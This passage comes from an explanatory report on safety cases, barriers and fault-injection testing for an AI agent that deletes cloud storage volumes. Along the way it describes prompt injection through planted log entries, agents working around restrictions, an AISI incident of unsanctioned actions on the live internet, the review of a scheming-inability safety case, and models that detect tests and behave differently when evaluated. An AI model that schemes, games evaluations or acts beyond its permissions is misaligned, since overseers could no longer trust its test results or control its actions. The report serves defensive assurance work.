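These barriers work only if somebody notices the loss and the agent cannot shorten the delay or delete the backups. They also don't help with effects that leave the company's control. The storage agent cannot recall a message telling customers that their data is gone, so the *send message* tool needs its own limits, such as a fixed list of internal recipients.

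Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, which shows an agent the changes it has made and lets it undo them. Of the 682 tasks, 21.2 percent still ended in harm, slightly more than with no gate. They attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent out. The difference is small, and YoloFS ran in different agent software, so the result does not show that the ability to undo changes makes harm more likely.

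On the 102 dangerous tasks with hidden effects, YoloFS reduced the share of runs that ended in harm from 71.6 to 35.3 percent. The agent undid changes in 66 runs. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. An agent that has misunderstood its task may see nothing wrong with the result, so the power to restore a volume should belong to its owner, who should be notified as soon as the delay begins.

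### A set of barriers for the storage agent

The company can now match barriers to the ten routes it collected. The delay and the separate backup apply to every deletion, so the table lists only the barriers that come before them.

| Route | Main barriers | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation to another agent | Gate checks the company's approval records and ignores claims by other agents | A false entry in the records |
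| Misread instruction | Credential limited to disposable volumes; engineers name the volumes | A wrongly labelled volume |
| Wrong environment or target | Rule against deleting attached volumes | A volume that a service attaches only once a year |
| Planted instruction | Limited credential; model-based gate that receives no log text | Deletion of a disposable volume that somebody still wants |
| Malformed call | Complete identifier, sent without a shell | An error that produces another valid identifier |
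| Repeated call | Each approval works once | Two approvals for the same mistaken request |
| Invented or stale approval | Approval names one volume and expires | A change of use within the day |
| Working around a restriction | Sandbox with one credential; task ends after repeated refusals | A permitted action with an unexpected effect |
| Excess credential | Limited credential, which the company tests by attempting a forbidden deletion | Permissions that the provider later changes |
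| Dormant or scheduled code | Company removes old scripts and cancels their credentials | A script that nobody remembers |

Most of these barriers are fixed limits, which are possible because the agent has only four tools and one dangerous command. A general coding agent would need to rely much more on models and people. The company could leave out the model-based gate at first, and add it if engineers continue to give vague instructions or if the agent takes on work that fixed rules cannot describe. It should include the delay from the start, because a forgotten script could still have a credential after the company cancels the ones it knows about.

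## Arguing that every route is blocked

The storage company now has a list of routes and a set of barriers, and somebody has to decide whether the agent may run. A safety case gives that person an argument to examine, made up of claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and reasoning that explains why the evidence supports the claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965 and reports that they have since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings.

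Writers most easily leave out the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim. Suppose testers send the gate 200 requests to delete volumes attached to running services, and it refuses them all. The company lists this result as evidence for the claim "the gate protects volumes that somebody needs". The result supports that claim only if the tested gate has the same rules as the one in use, and if attachment to a running service is a good sign that somebody needs the volume. Neither assumption appears in the test log, so a reviewer who sees only the claim and the log may not think to question them. Feakins and colleagues find this fault in a published safety case for AI, which places evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Goal Structuring Notation, described by Kelly (2003), uses separate shapes for claims, reasoning and evidence, which makes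 a missing step easier to see.

### The storage agent's safety case

The top claim has to name the system, the loss and the acceptable risk. Here the limit of one loss in ten years is illustrative:

> With the maintenance agent running up to 10,000 tasks a year in the company's cloud account, unwanted deletions will permanently destroy a production volume less than once in ten years on average.

Four claims support it:

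| Claim | Reasoning | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The list of routes is adequate | Two teams searched separately with different methods, and recent incidents all fit the list | Both teams' lists; records of incidents and near misses |
| Each route has a working barrier | Testers tried each route, and its barriers stopped enough of the attempts | Measured miss rates; trial restorations from backup |
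| The barriers do not fail together | No two barriers rely on the same credential, software or source of information | A record of what each barrier depends on; tests that disable one barrier and check the rest |
| The system in use is the one analysed | The model, instructions, tools, permissions and provider settings match those in the analysis | A dated record of each; a daily automatic comparison with the live account |

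If all four claims hold, the company can multiply its miss rates and apply the result to the agent that is running. The fault tree's estimate of 0.0085 losses a year would then be well below the limit of 0.1. One false claim can invalidate the argument. For example, storing the backups on the volumes they protect would raise the estimate to 0.17, above the limit.

The claim about the list is the weakest because the company cannot inspect a route that nobody has thought of, whereas it can attack a barrier, trace what the barrier depends on or compare two sets of settings. The best evidence for the claim is indirect. In the trials that compared two lists, the teams together had probably found between half and four-fifths of what was there. The claim about the system in use is much easier to check, but it goes out of date fastest because the provider can change a permission overnight.

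The company can avoid relying on a list of causes by arguing that a usable copy survives any deletion, because a separate backup and a delay work whatever the cause. It would still have to list the ways a copy could be missing, but that list is shorter and concerns ordinary software.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

A *defeater* is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. In *eliminative argumentation*, the writers list the defeaters for each claim and try to rule them out one at a time. Any they cannot rule out stay in the document. Confidence in the claim comes from ruling out defeaters, so collecting only favourable results does not increase it.

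Several people should look for defeaters at different times. For the example case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), the team reviewed the doubts recorded against an earlier case, held a group session to find more, and added others as they wrote.

Suppose a company claims that its deletion gate protects volumes somebody needs. One defeater is that **a deletion could reach the provider without passing the gate**. The company asks the provider for every credential that can delete volumes and finds three, which belong to the agent's harness, an old cleanup script and an engineer. It cancels the script's credential and moves the agent's from the harness into the gate, so the agent can't delete a volume without going through the gate. It then compares the provider's log with the gate's. The provider recorded 412 deletions last month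 and the gate approved 409 (illustrative figures), and the other three turn out to be deletions the engineer made by hand. The company can now mark this defeater as removed for the agent, as long as it keeps comparing the logs and investigates each mismatch.

Another defeater is that **a volume attached to no service may still be needed**, which would make the claim false even if the gate worked perfectly. The company adds a rule that the gate must refuse any volume that a service has used in the past 13 months, which protects the year-end accounts. Then an engineer points out that the company must keep some archives for seven years although nobody opens them, so no record of use will identify those volumes. The company asks the owners of its 600 detached volumes to confirm what they need and puts the 30 without a known owner beyond the agent's reach (again, illustrative figures). This reduces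 the defeater but doesn't remove it, because an owner can be wrong about an archive that a predecessor created.

The safety case should state how many volumes this affects, how long their backups last, and who has accepted the remaining risk and until when. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) requires this for any doubt that remains in the case for a safety-critical system. Such a doubt does not prove that the system is unsafe, but the company cannot honestly call the risk acceptable until somebody has assessed it.

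Removing 19 of 20 defeaters does not give the company 95 percent confidence, because the last one may be what destroys the main database. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* examined more elaborate ways to calculate confidence and found little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results in practice. Their inventors usually give one example with a plausible answer instead of running an experiment.

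### Nuclear weapon safety

The oldest developed argument that a system will not act unintentionally concerns American nuclear weapons, which must detonate if the president orders it and never otherwise. Their designers cannot list every crash, fire or human error that might affect a weapon, so the storage company's weakest claim would be much harder to defend here.

Early nuclear weapons kept their nuclear material separate until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began to seal it inside, so switches had to keep electrical signals from reaching the parts that cause detonation. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the breakup of a bomber over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. One of its bombs had four safety mechanisms. That one accident damaged or activated three of them, and a single low-voltage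 switch prevented the detonation.

In 1968 Carl Walske, an assistant to the US secretary of defense, set numerical limits that remain nearly unchanged in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*. Before a weapon receives the signals that prepare it for use, the probability of a nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime, in normal conditions
- one in a million for each accident or other abnormal event

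The accident limit assumes that an accident has happened, so nobody can meet it by arguing that crashes are rare. Earlier estimates were inconsistent on this point, and often didn't specify whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

The storage company could set a limit of the same kind. In its fault tree, about one in 1,200 unwanted requests (0.1 × 0.17 × 0.05) end in permanent loss despite the credential, the gate and the backups. This figure excludes the model's error rate, which is the least reliable number in the tree, but the figure still depends on how ambiguous the requests are.

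No accident record could confirm the nuclear limits. Even 100 accidents without a detonation would be compatible with a probability of about 3 percent per accident, 30,000 times the limit. When Sandia's engineers tested components in fires, they also found that circuit boards melted and made new connections, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They therefore looked for features that would behave predictably in almost any accident, and settled on three principles:

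| Principle | In a weapon | Possible equivalent for the storage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | A barrier keeps outside energy away from the parts needed for detonation | The agent's environment contains no credential that can delete production volumes |
| Incompatibility | Only a complex signal that accidents are extremely unlikely to imitate can open the way through the barrier | Deletion needs a one-time code for that volume, which a person obtains outside the agent's environment |
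| Inoperability | In a severe accident, a part needed for detonation fails before the barrier does | The deletion credential expires within minutes unless a working gate renews it |

Incompatibility requires an approval signal that is unlikely to occur by accident. Many approval systems accept the word "yes", which appears constantly in ordinary text, so an agent can mistake an automated message for consent. A code tied to one volume is much harder to produce by accident. Inoperability requires that the agent lose the ability to delete if the gate crashes. Unused volumes then stay in the account until somebody repairs the gate.

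Designers add a fourth principle, independence, because they cannot test a single device enough to show that it fails only once in a million times. Two safety subsystems that each fail once in a thousand times can together reach that rate if they fail independently. Weaver says this independence becomes harder to ensure as a design grows more complex. Modern weapons typically use two different switches that respond to different signals.

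The comparison with an agent is limited because lightning does not search for the right signal. An agent trying to finish its task may look for the code in files and messages, and an attacker will. Nuclear safety has also been slow and expensive. In the late 1950s the Army opposed an extra safety switch because it might stop a weapon from working when needed, and only half the stockpile had the new design in 1990, two decades after engineers recommended it. Sandia National Laboratories gives its independent assessors separate funding and managers. The storage company could copy this practice cheaply by choosing a reviewer who does not report to the team that built the agent.

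### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case should have identified that danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the manufacturers had written the case without any help from the crews and engineers who used the aircraft. They handed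 it over as complete although they had not properly dealt with 40 percent of the risks, including the fatal one.

Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". The storage company could end up with the same thing if it hired a consultant who never speaks to the engineers on duty, or treated a year without a lost volume as proof of safety. Haddon-Cave wanted organisations to write short documents themselves, with a major role for the people who operate the equipment. He also proposed the name "risk case", to remind writers to manage risk rather than assume safety.

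Nancy Leveson, who helped develop STPA, objects to the whole approach. She writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always make a case that something is safe, and that those whose goal is to prove safety will notice the evidence that supports it. She also sees almost no evidence that safety cases work, and would not certify a system based on one. In a mailing-list discussion, Leveson (2014) said that a prescribed process avoids the bias toward supporting evidence because the developer does not choose what to show the regulator.

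She overstates parts of her argument. She writes that the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility on the use of safety cases, but Haddon-Cave lists seven causes, starting with design flaws from the 1960s. A prescribed process also does not remove all bias, because an analyst who follows every step of STPA may stop looking for harmful contexts once the table is full.

The reply, *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, is by a consultant who helped build Britain's offshore safety regime after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. He accepts that confirmation bias is a real problem and says that a capable regulator must challenge each safety case. He argues that prescriptive rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe. He also cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that Britain's safety case regulations had improved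 hazard identification, though opinions on their wider effects were mixed. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they too take confirmation bias seriously.

Nobody has settled whether safety cases prevent accidents, because major accidents are rare and a country that introduces safety cases usually changes other things too. The evidence that safety cases are prone to confirmation bias is much stronger. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Listing defeaters helps only if the person who lists them wants to find one that invalidates the case. At the storage company, that person should probably be an engineer who would have to restore the lost data.

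### Safety cases for advanced AI

AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have adopted the term "safety case" in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering at the University of York, argue that research on AI safety cases has borrowed the name without much of the practice. Their main complaint is that many of these cases begin when a model is finished and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. A safety case for an aircraft engine includes successful tests, but it also shows how engineers reduced the engine's dangers throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues want an AI safety case to start before training and continue until the developer withdraws the system.

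They outline such a case with placeholders for evidence, such as an "X%" reduction in harmful outputs. The outline shows how to arrange the argument but leaves open whether anyone could fill it in for a current model. They also criticise proposals to review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. They point out that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that Britain's Ministry of Defence later rejected the idea.

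Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on the work. They praised the argument's clear structure and its openness about some of its weaknesses, but found that it did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "the model" included tools, memory and other software. It also described the setting as "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant one research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

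The reviewers also disputed the premise that an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do severe harm. They cited Knight Capital's losses and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In both events, a change reached a powerful system and ordinary controls failed to stop it. These accidents show that ordinary oversight can miss a disastrous action even when nobody tries to hide it, but they do not show that Gemini could succeed at the deliberate scheming that the DeepMind case concerns.

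The review may have been stricter than the document deserved. The reviewers judged it as support for a decision to deploy the model, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or written it as research. They had little contact with the company and did not see any unpublished supporting analyses.

Two of their methods would suit the storage company. They wrote *counter-cases*, structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment, and they worked out their own routes to harm instead of relying on DeepMind's. Their complaint about definitions also applies. "The agent" in the storage company's top claim has to mean the model together with its instructions, harness, tools, gate and credentials, because a change to any of these could invalidate the argument.

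### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act does not require a safety case by that name, but Article 9 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system to identify and analyse the known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks that the system poses to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use it as intended. The provider must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, test the system and judge the remaining risk acceptable.

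These duties do not apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for eight listed categories of use. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change what the risk-management duty requires, and Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that it mainly bought time. Other parts of the Act are already in force, and the European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect in 2028, according to its briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

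The storage agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, unless it served as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure. "Reasonably foreseeable" is still a useful minimum standard. It doesn't require a complete list of possible failures, but it covers more than those a company has already suffered. After the PocketOS deletion, a provider would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent using an overly powerful credential.

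Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models face separate duties under the Act. Under the accompanying code of practice, they are expected to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts do not agree on what they are. A developer can therefore choose a method that suits its conclusion, which is the bias Leveson warns about.

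American military policy comes closest to addressing unintended execution directly. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is meant to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in autonomous weapons that could lead to "unintended engagements", defined as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. Like the definition of unintended execution, this one depends on what the responsible people wanted. The directive calls for realistic testing, and for weapons that stop or ask an operator for further input when they cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area. But it is department policy, not a statute, and covers only weapons, so it places no duty on a company whose agent deletes the wrong volume.

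## Testing the barriers and renewing the evidence

The storage company's safety case claims that each route has a working barrier and that the barriers do not fail together. Both claims depend on tests, and ordinary use tests the barriers far too slowly. In the illustrative figures, the agent makes ten unwanted deletion requests a year. The gate stops about eight and the credential stops most of the rest, so the backups are needed only about once every six years.

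Testers therefore cause the faults themselves, which engineers call *fault injection*. In a related practice, chaos engineering, engineers deliberately break parts of a live service. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces chaos engineering to Netflix's "Simian Army".

### Injecting faults

The tester works in a copy of the account that holds dummy volumes and no production credential. She introduces one fault, lets the agent continue and records which barrier, if any, prevents a wrong deletion.

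| Fault | How the tester introduces it | Barrier that should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong environment label | Gives a volume in use the name of a test copy | Rule against deleting attached volumes |
| Timeout | Withholds the provider's reply after a deletion | Approval that works once |
| Duplicate message | Delivers the same request twice | Approval that works once |
| Stale approval | Puts a volume back into use after its approval | Expiry date; rule against deleting attached volumes |
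| Planted instruction | Adds a log entry that orders another deletion | Limited credential; model-based gate |

She runs each case without the fault as well, because a system with enough defects of its own can hide the injected ones, as Boston and colleagues found with their planted document errors. She also checks that the fault took effect. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) put a program between agents and their tools that delayed, dropped or corrupted the replies. The average task score fell 60 percent, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But no fault occurred in 55 of the 450 runs meant to contain one, often because the agent never called a tool. Without those runs, the score fell 67 percent.

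The researchers based the mix of faults on problems that users had reported in 1,774 open-source projects. A model with 120 billion parameters did not keep a larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. The scores measure task quality, not unwanted actions, but this result is a reason to retest the surrounding software even after moving to a better model.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) is a direct study of unwanted actions. An operation is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Xu built a program that carries out an agent's requests on a simulated system of alerts, tickets and cases, then injected crashes, lost replies, outdated permissions and duplicate requests. A separate record at the target showed what had happened. Xu compared the full program with three simpler versions, then removed safeguards from the full one. There were 7,513 trials on Windows and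 the same number on Linux, and the results below were identical on both.

| Fault | Outcome counted | Full program | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid or outdated permission | Unauthorised action | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 with no permission check |
| Crash or duplicate request | Repeated action | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Crash just after the action | Program cannot tell whether the action happened | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 when it does not ask the target |

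The last row explains the paper's title. Without the step that queries the target to find out what happened, the program still never repeated an action, but it could not determine what it had done. A storage agent in that position would work from an incorrect inventory.

Whether an action was repeated also depended on its type. In a follow-up with lost and delayed replies, the simpler versions always duplicated new alerts and ticket updates but never duplicated a change that first checked the case's current state. Similarly, repeating a command to delete a volume by its identifier would have no further effect, but repeating "delete the oldest volume" would delete another volume.

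The permission check did not measurably slow the program, but the full set of safeguards cut its speed to about a seventh. That would hardly matter to an agent with 27 tasks a day. More awkwardly, when Xu injected faults into the writing of evidence records, the full program left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it was designed to stop rather than finish without evidence. A company has to decide whether it wants that behavior.

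### What the tester should record

Knowing that an agent acted on false information is not enough to choose a remedy. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline booking tool that falsely reported changing a reservation. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. The agent had seen the unchanged reservation beforehand in only 17 of those runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

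Most of these agents had therefore failed to check rather than ignored what they saw. The storage company could fix the failure to check by making the harness read the volume list after each deletion, but this would do little for an agent that disregards the list. In a paired test, removing a cue to reread the reservation raised the number of runs that relied on the false report from 76 of 115 to all 115. The tester's log should show when the agent received each piece of information and what it did next.

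A tester needs to repeat the same fault with and without a remedy to find out whether the remedy works. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) does this by recording a tool's replies and replaying them with one altered. For the weakest of the five agents tested, automatic retries raised success after timeouts from as low as 30 percent to 100 percent. When the data was out of date, that agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever remedy was tried. Retries can also make a harness delete a second volume, so a tester who adds them should run the duplicate-message test again.

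### One barrier at a time, then all together

If the gate refuses every request in a test, the test doesn't exercise the credential or the backups. The tester therefore tests each barrier separately. She replaces the gate with one that approves everything and checks whether the provider refuses the forbidden deletions. Then she restores the real gate, gives the agent a credential that covers every dummy volume, and checks what the gate lets through. To test the backups, she deletes volumes herself and tries to restore them.

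Removing several safeguards at once makes the result hard to interpret. In one of Xu's comparisons, removing four related record-keeping functions reduced successful recoveries from 300 of 300 to 200 of 300, but the experiment cannot show which of the four mattered.

Testing barriers one at a time can miss a single cause that defeats several of them. For example, restoring a backup while the original volume still exists can succeed even if the backup is stored on that volume. A combined test would delete the volume through the agent, with every barrier in place, and then try to restore it. The tester should also crash the gate in the middle of a task to confirm that deletions stop rather than go through unchecked.

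### What a clean test shows

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which so good a result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

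p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 100 clean tasks, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent.

The storage agent's fault tree predicts 8.5 losses in 10 million tasks. To confirm that figure from use alone, the company would need about 3.5 million loss-free tasks (3 / 0.00000085), which would take 353 years at 10,000 tasks a year. A system whose true rate was exactly 8.5 in 10 million would have only a 5 percent chance of completing that many tasks without a loss. The safety case sets a looser limit of one loss in ten years, or one in 100,000 tasks, but confirming it would still take 300,000 loss-free tasks, or 30 years.

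The problem is much worse for systems that lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider flight software that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing it until a single failure occurred would take over a million years on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure for a time *t₀* should put the probability of no failure for a further time *t* at t₀ / (t₀ + t). After one loss-free year, the storage company would have a one in two chance of another loss-free year and a one in eleven chance of ten more. Greater confidence has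 to come from other evidence, such as knowledge of the design.

### Why the burden moves to independence

Fault injection shortens the test because the company does not have to wait for the agent to make a mistake. In the fault tree, about one in 1,200 unwanted requests gets past the gate and the credential with no usable backup available. By the rule of three, about 3,500 injected requests without a loss would support that figure.

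Testing the barriers separately would take about 108 trials instead of 3,500. If about 30 trials of the credential, 18 of the gate and 60 of the backups produced no failures, the upper limits on their failure probabilities would be 0.1, 0.17 and 0.05, the values in the tree. The trials have to differ from one another, since sending the same forbidden request to a fixed rule 30 times provides no more evidence than sending it once. The company can multiply the three limits only if the barriers fail independently, which these trials don't test.

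Butler and Finelli show how far off an estimate can be when it assumes that failures are independent. Suppose three versions of a program vote on each output, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and at least two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will calculate about three system failures in 100 million hours, when the actual number is about 1,000. Proving that joint failures are rare enough takes as long as testing the whole system, which the separate tests were supposed to avoid.

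Experiments have found such dependence. In one that Butler and Finelli describe, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain this partly by some inputs being harder than others, so one version's failure makes the next version's failure more likely. Ambiguous requests are hard inputs for both the storage agent and its gate.

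The storage company can run the combined test as well as the separate ones, because its target is modest and software can generate the requests. The combined test should include ambiguous requests, misleading names and planted text in realistic proportions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, but that the main doubts are now whether the test set-up is faithful and whether it judges each result correctly. For example, if the simulated provider keeps backups after a deletion but the real one erases them, 3,500 trials would pass without revealing that the backups could be lost.

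### Small tests and repeated cases

Most real tests have some failures, and then the company needs an interval rather than an upper limit. The gate missed 9 of 52 actions, which is a miss rate of 17 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 9 to 30 percent. If the other figures in the fault tree are right, the expected time between losses is between 67 and about 220 years. A tester needs roughly four times as many actions to halve the width of the interval.

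The interval accounts only for chance variation in which actions were sampled. It does not cover a different mix of requests, such as one with more ambiguous requests, on which Ji and colleagues found a much higher miss rate.

It also assumes that the trials are independent, but tests often repeat a few situations many times. Xu's 7,513 trials on each platform came from only 24 invented cases. In the follow-up with lost and delayed replies, if each trial counts separately, the probability that the full program's advantage over the simplest arose by chance was less than one in a billion billion. When Xu grouped the trials by their 12 underlying cases, the full program did better in eight and equally well in four, which chance alone would produce about once in 128 times. Xu offers this second calculation only as an illustration, but it is a fairer guide to how the safeguards would perform in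 new cases.

### Rates, exposure and clustering

Failures in the field need the same care. Pan and colleagues reanalyzed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when a driverless car left autonomous mode on a public road in California. They divided each company's monthly count by its mileage, which measures the cars' *exposure* to such events, and estimated how the rate changed over time.

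| Company | Events | Events per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Variation (1 = independent events) | Change distinguishable from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 | No |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 | Yes |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 | Yes |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 | No |

Waymo had the most events but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's only about 100,000. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was also 2.03 times what independent events would produce. This can happen when events cluster, or when the routes or the fleet change. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the uncertainty in Waymo's trend by the square root of that ratio, about 1.4, and they conclude that it would have been more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress.

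For the storage agent, the rate is calculated per attempted deletion instead of per mile. If one faulty list leads to 45 wrong deletions in a night, the company should count one incident and record its size separately. Otherwise that night would dominate the year's rate, and a quiet year afterwards would look like a large improvement. The choice of event also matters. Counting how often a car leaves autonomous mode can include harmless exits and miss dangerous driving that occurs in that mode. Similarly, counting refused requests misses the wrong ones that the gate approved.

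### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, checked the models' written reasoning on hazardous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. Among episodes with readable reasoning, these signs appeared in 19 percent of those with a single exchange and 6 percent of those in which the model controlled the robot continuously. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of the cases, acted unsafely in 24 percent of its episodes with these signs and 39 percent of its episodes without them.

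Suspicion may not have caused the whole difference, because an obviously dangerous task is both easier to recognise as a test and easier to refuse. The researchers found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes, and in one episode it may have led the model to comply. The model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response in a simulated test, but then decided that the test probably required it to pour the liquid, and poured it.

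Other findings also conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites both "Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety" and "Evaluation awareness in language models has limited effect on behaviour". As the word "unverbalized" implies, a model might also suspect a test without writing that it does, and a search of its reasoning would then miss the suspicion.

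Suppose the storage agent's model suspects a test in half of its trial tasks, and suspicion makes it more careful by the same proportion as DeepSeek's model. If it makes unwanted requests in 0.1 percent of real tasks, the trial would show about 0.08 percent. The company would underestimate its losses by a fifth, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty in the gate's miss rate. The danger is greater with a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it. A clean trial of any length would then provide no evidence about real use, and the rule of three would not apply.

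A model-based gate could behave differently if a task looks like a test. This cannot happen with the credential, the fixed rules or the backups, because they are ordinary software. To make tests harder to recognise, the company can replay past tasks with their real volume names and logs instead of inventing tidy examples. It should also compare how often requests are refused in tests and in real use, since a large gap would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative.

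### When evidence expires

Test results belong to the system that produced them, so Pan and colleagues would have a company document every change and retest whatever it affects. For the storage agent, that could mean:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that usually survives |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Rate of unwanted requests; the gate's miss rate, because the new model may make different mistakes | Tests of the credential and backups |
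| New instructions | The same two rates, for the tasks that the wording affects | Tests of the credential and backups |
| New tool | The list of routes; combined tests | Tests of barriers that the tool cannot change |
| Wider permissions | Tests of the credential; combined tests | The gate's miss rate on the old kinds of request |
| Change by the cloud provider | Tests of the credential, the delay and the backups | Rate of unwanted requests, if the tools still return the same information |

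A repair is also a change to the system, so in principle the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero after each repair. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a system, and that the only way to be confident of a repair seems to be a long period of use without a failure.

This severely limits what a company can learn from ordinary use. If the company changes something every month, the storage agent completes about 830 tasks between changes. Even if none of them ends in an unwanted deletion, the company can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is below about one in 280. Automated fault-injection tests that run overnight after each change can provide much stronger evidence. The company should also run them weekly, even when it has changed nothing, because the provider may change a permission without telling anyone.

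### Learning from near misses

A *near miss* is an unwanted action that a barrier stopped or that did no harm for some other reason. The storage agent should produce about ten unwanted requests a year but less than one loss a century, so near misses provide far more information about its routes than losses do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an attempt, during its tests of whether models cheat in cybersecurity challenges, that did no damage and leaked nothing but could have succeeded in a less secure test environment. The institute then tightened security further. A company that counted only losses would have had no reason to investigate the attempt.

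Reliability engineers handle such events with a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system*. For each near miss or incident, the storage company would:

1. Record the request, the versions of the model, instructions and tools, the barriers that acted, and the number of deletions attempted in that period.
2. Trace the first error and match it to a route on the list, or add a new route.
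3. Change a barrier if the existing ones stopped the action only by luck.
4. Turn the event into a test case and run it after every later change.
5. Compare the rates before and after, allowing for workload and clustering.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of this kind for agent misbehaviour, and says it will keep adding to the 52 real actions it used to test its gate. Testing against a log of past events favours barriers that engineers have already adjusted to catch those events, so the company should withhold some cases from the people who write the rules.

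Other organisations' incidents can add to the list even when they don't provide a rate. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a tester could leave a dummy credential in an unrelated file and see whether the agent uses it. Some reports do include the exposure needed to calculate a rate. The institute's account of its July 2026 incident, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*, reports 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts, or about one for every six attempts. All the attempts involved the same two challenges, and the developers' usual safety filters were off, so the figure does not apply to agents in ordinary use.

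Near misses may rise because the agent is making more mistakes or because a better gate is catching mistakes that used to get through. The log omits unwanted deletions that every barrier allowed and nobody noticed. To look for these, the company can pick approved deletions at random and ask the volumes' owners whether they agreed. If 300 owners in a row say yes, the share of approved deletions that were unwanted is probably below 1 percent.

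## Routes that nobody listed

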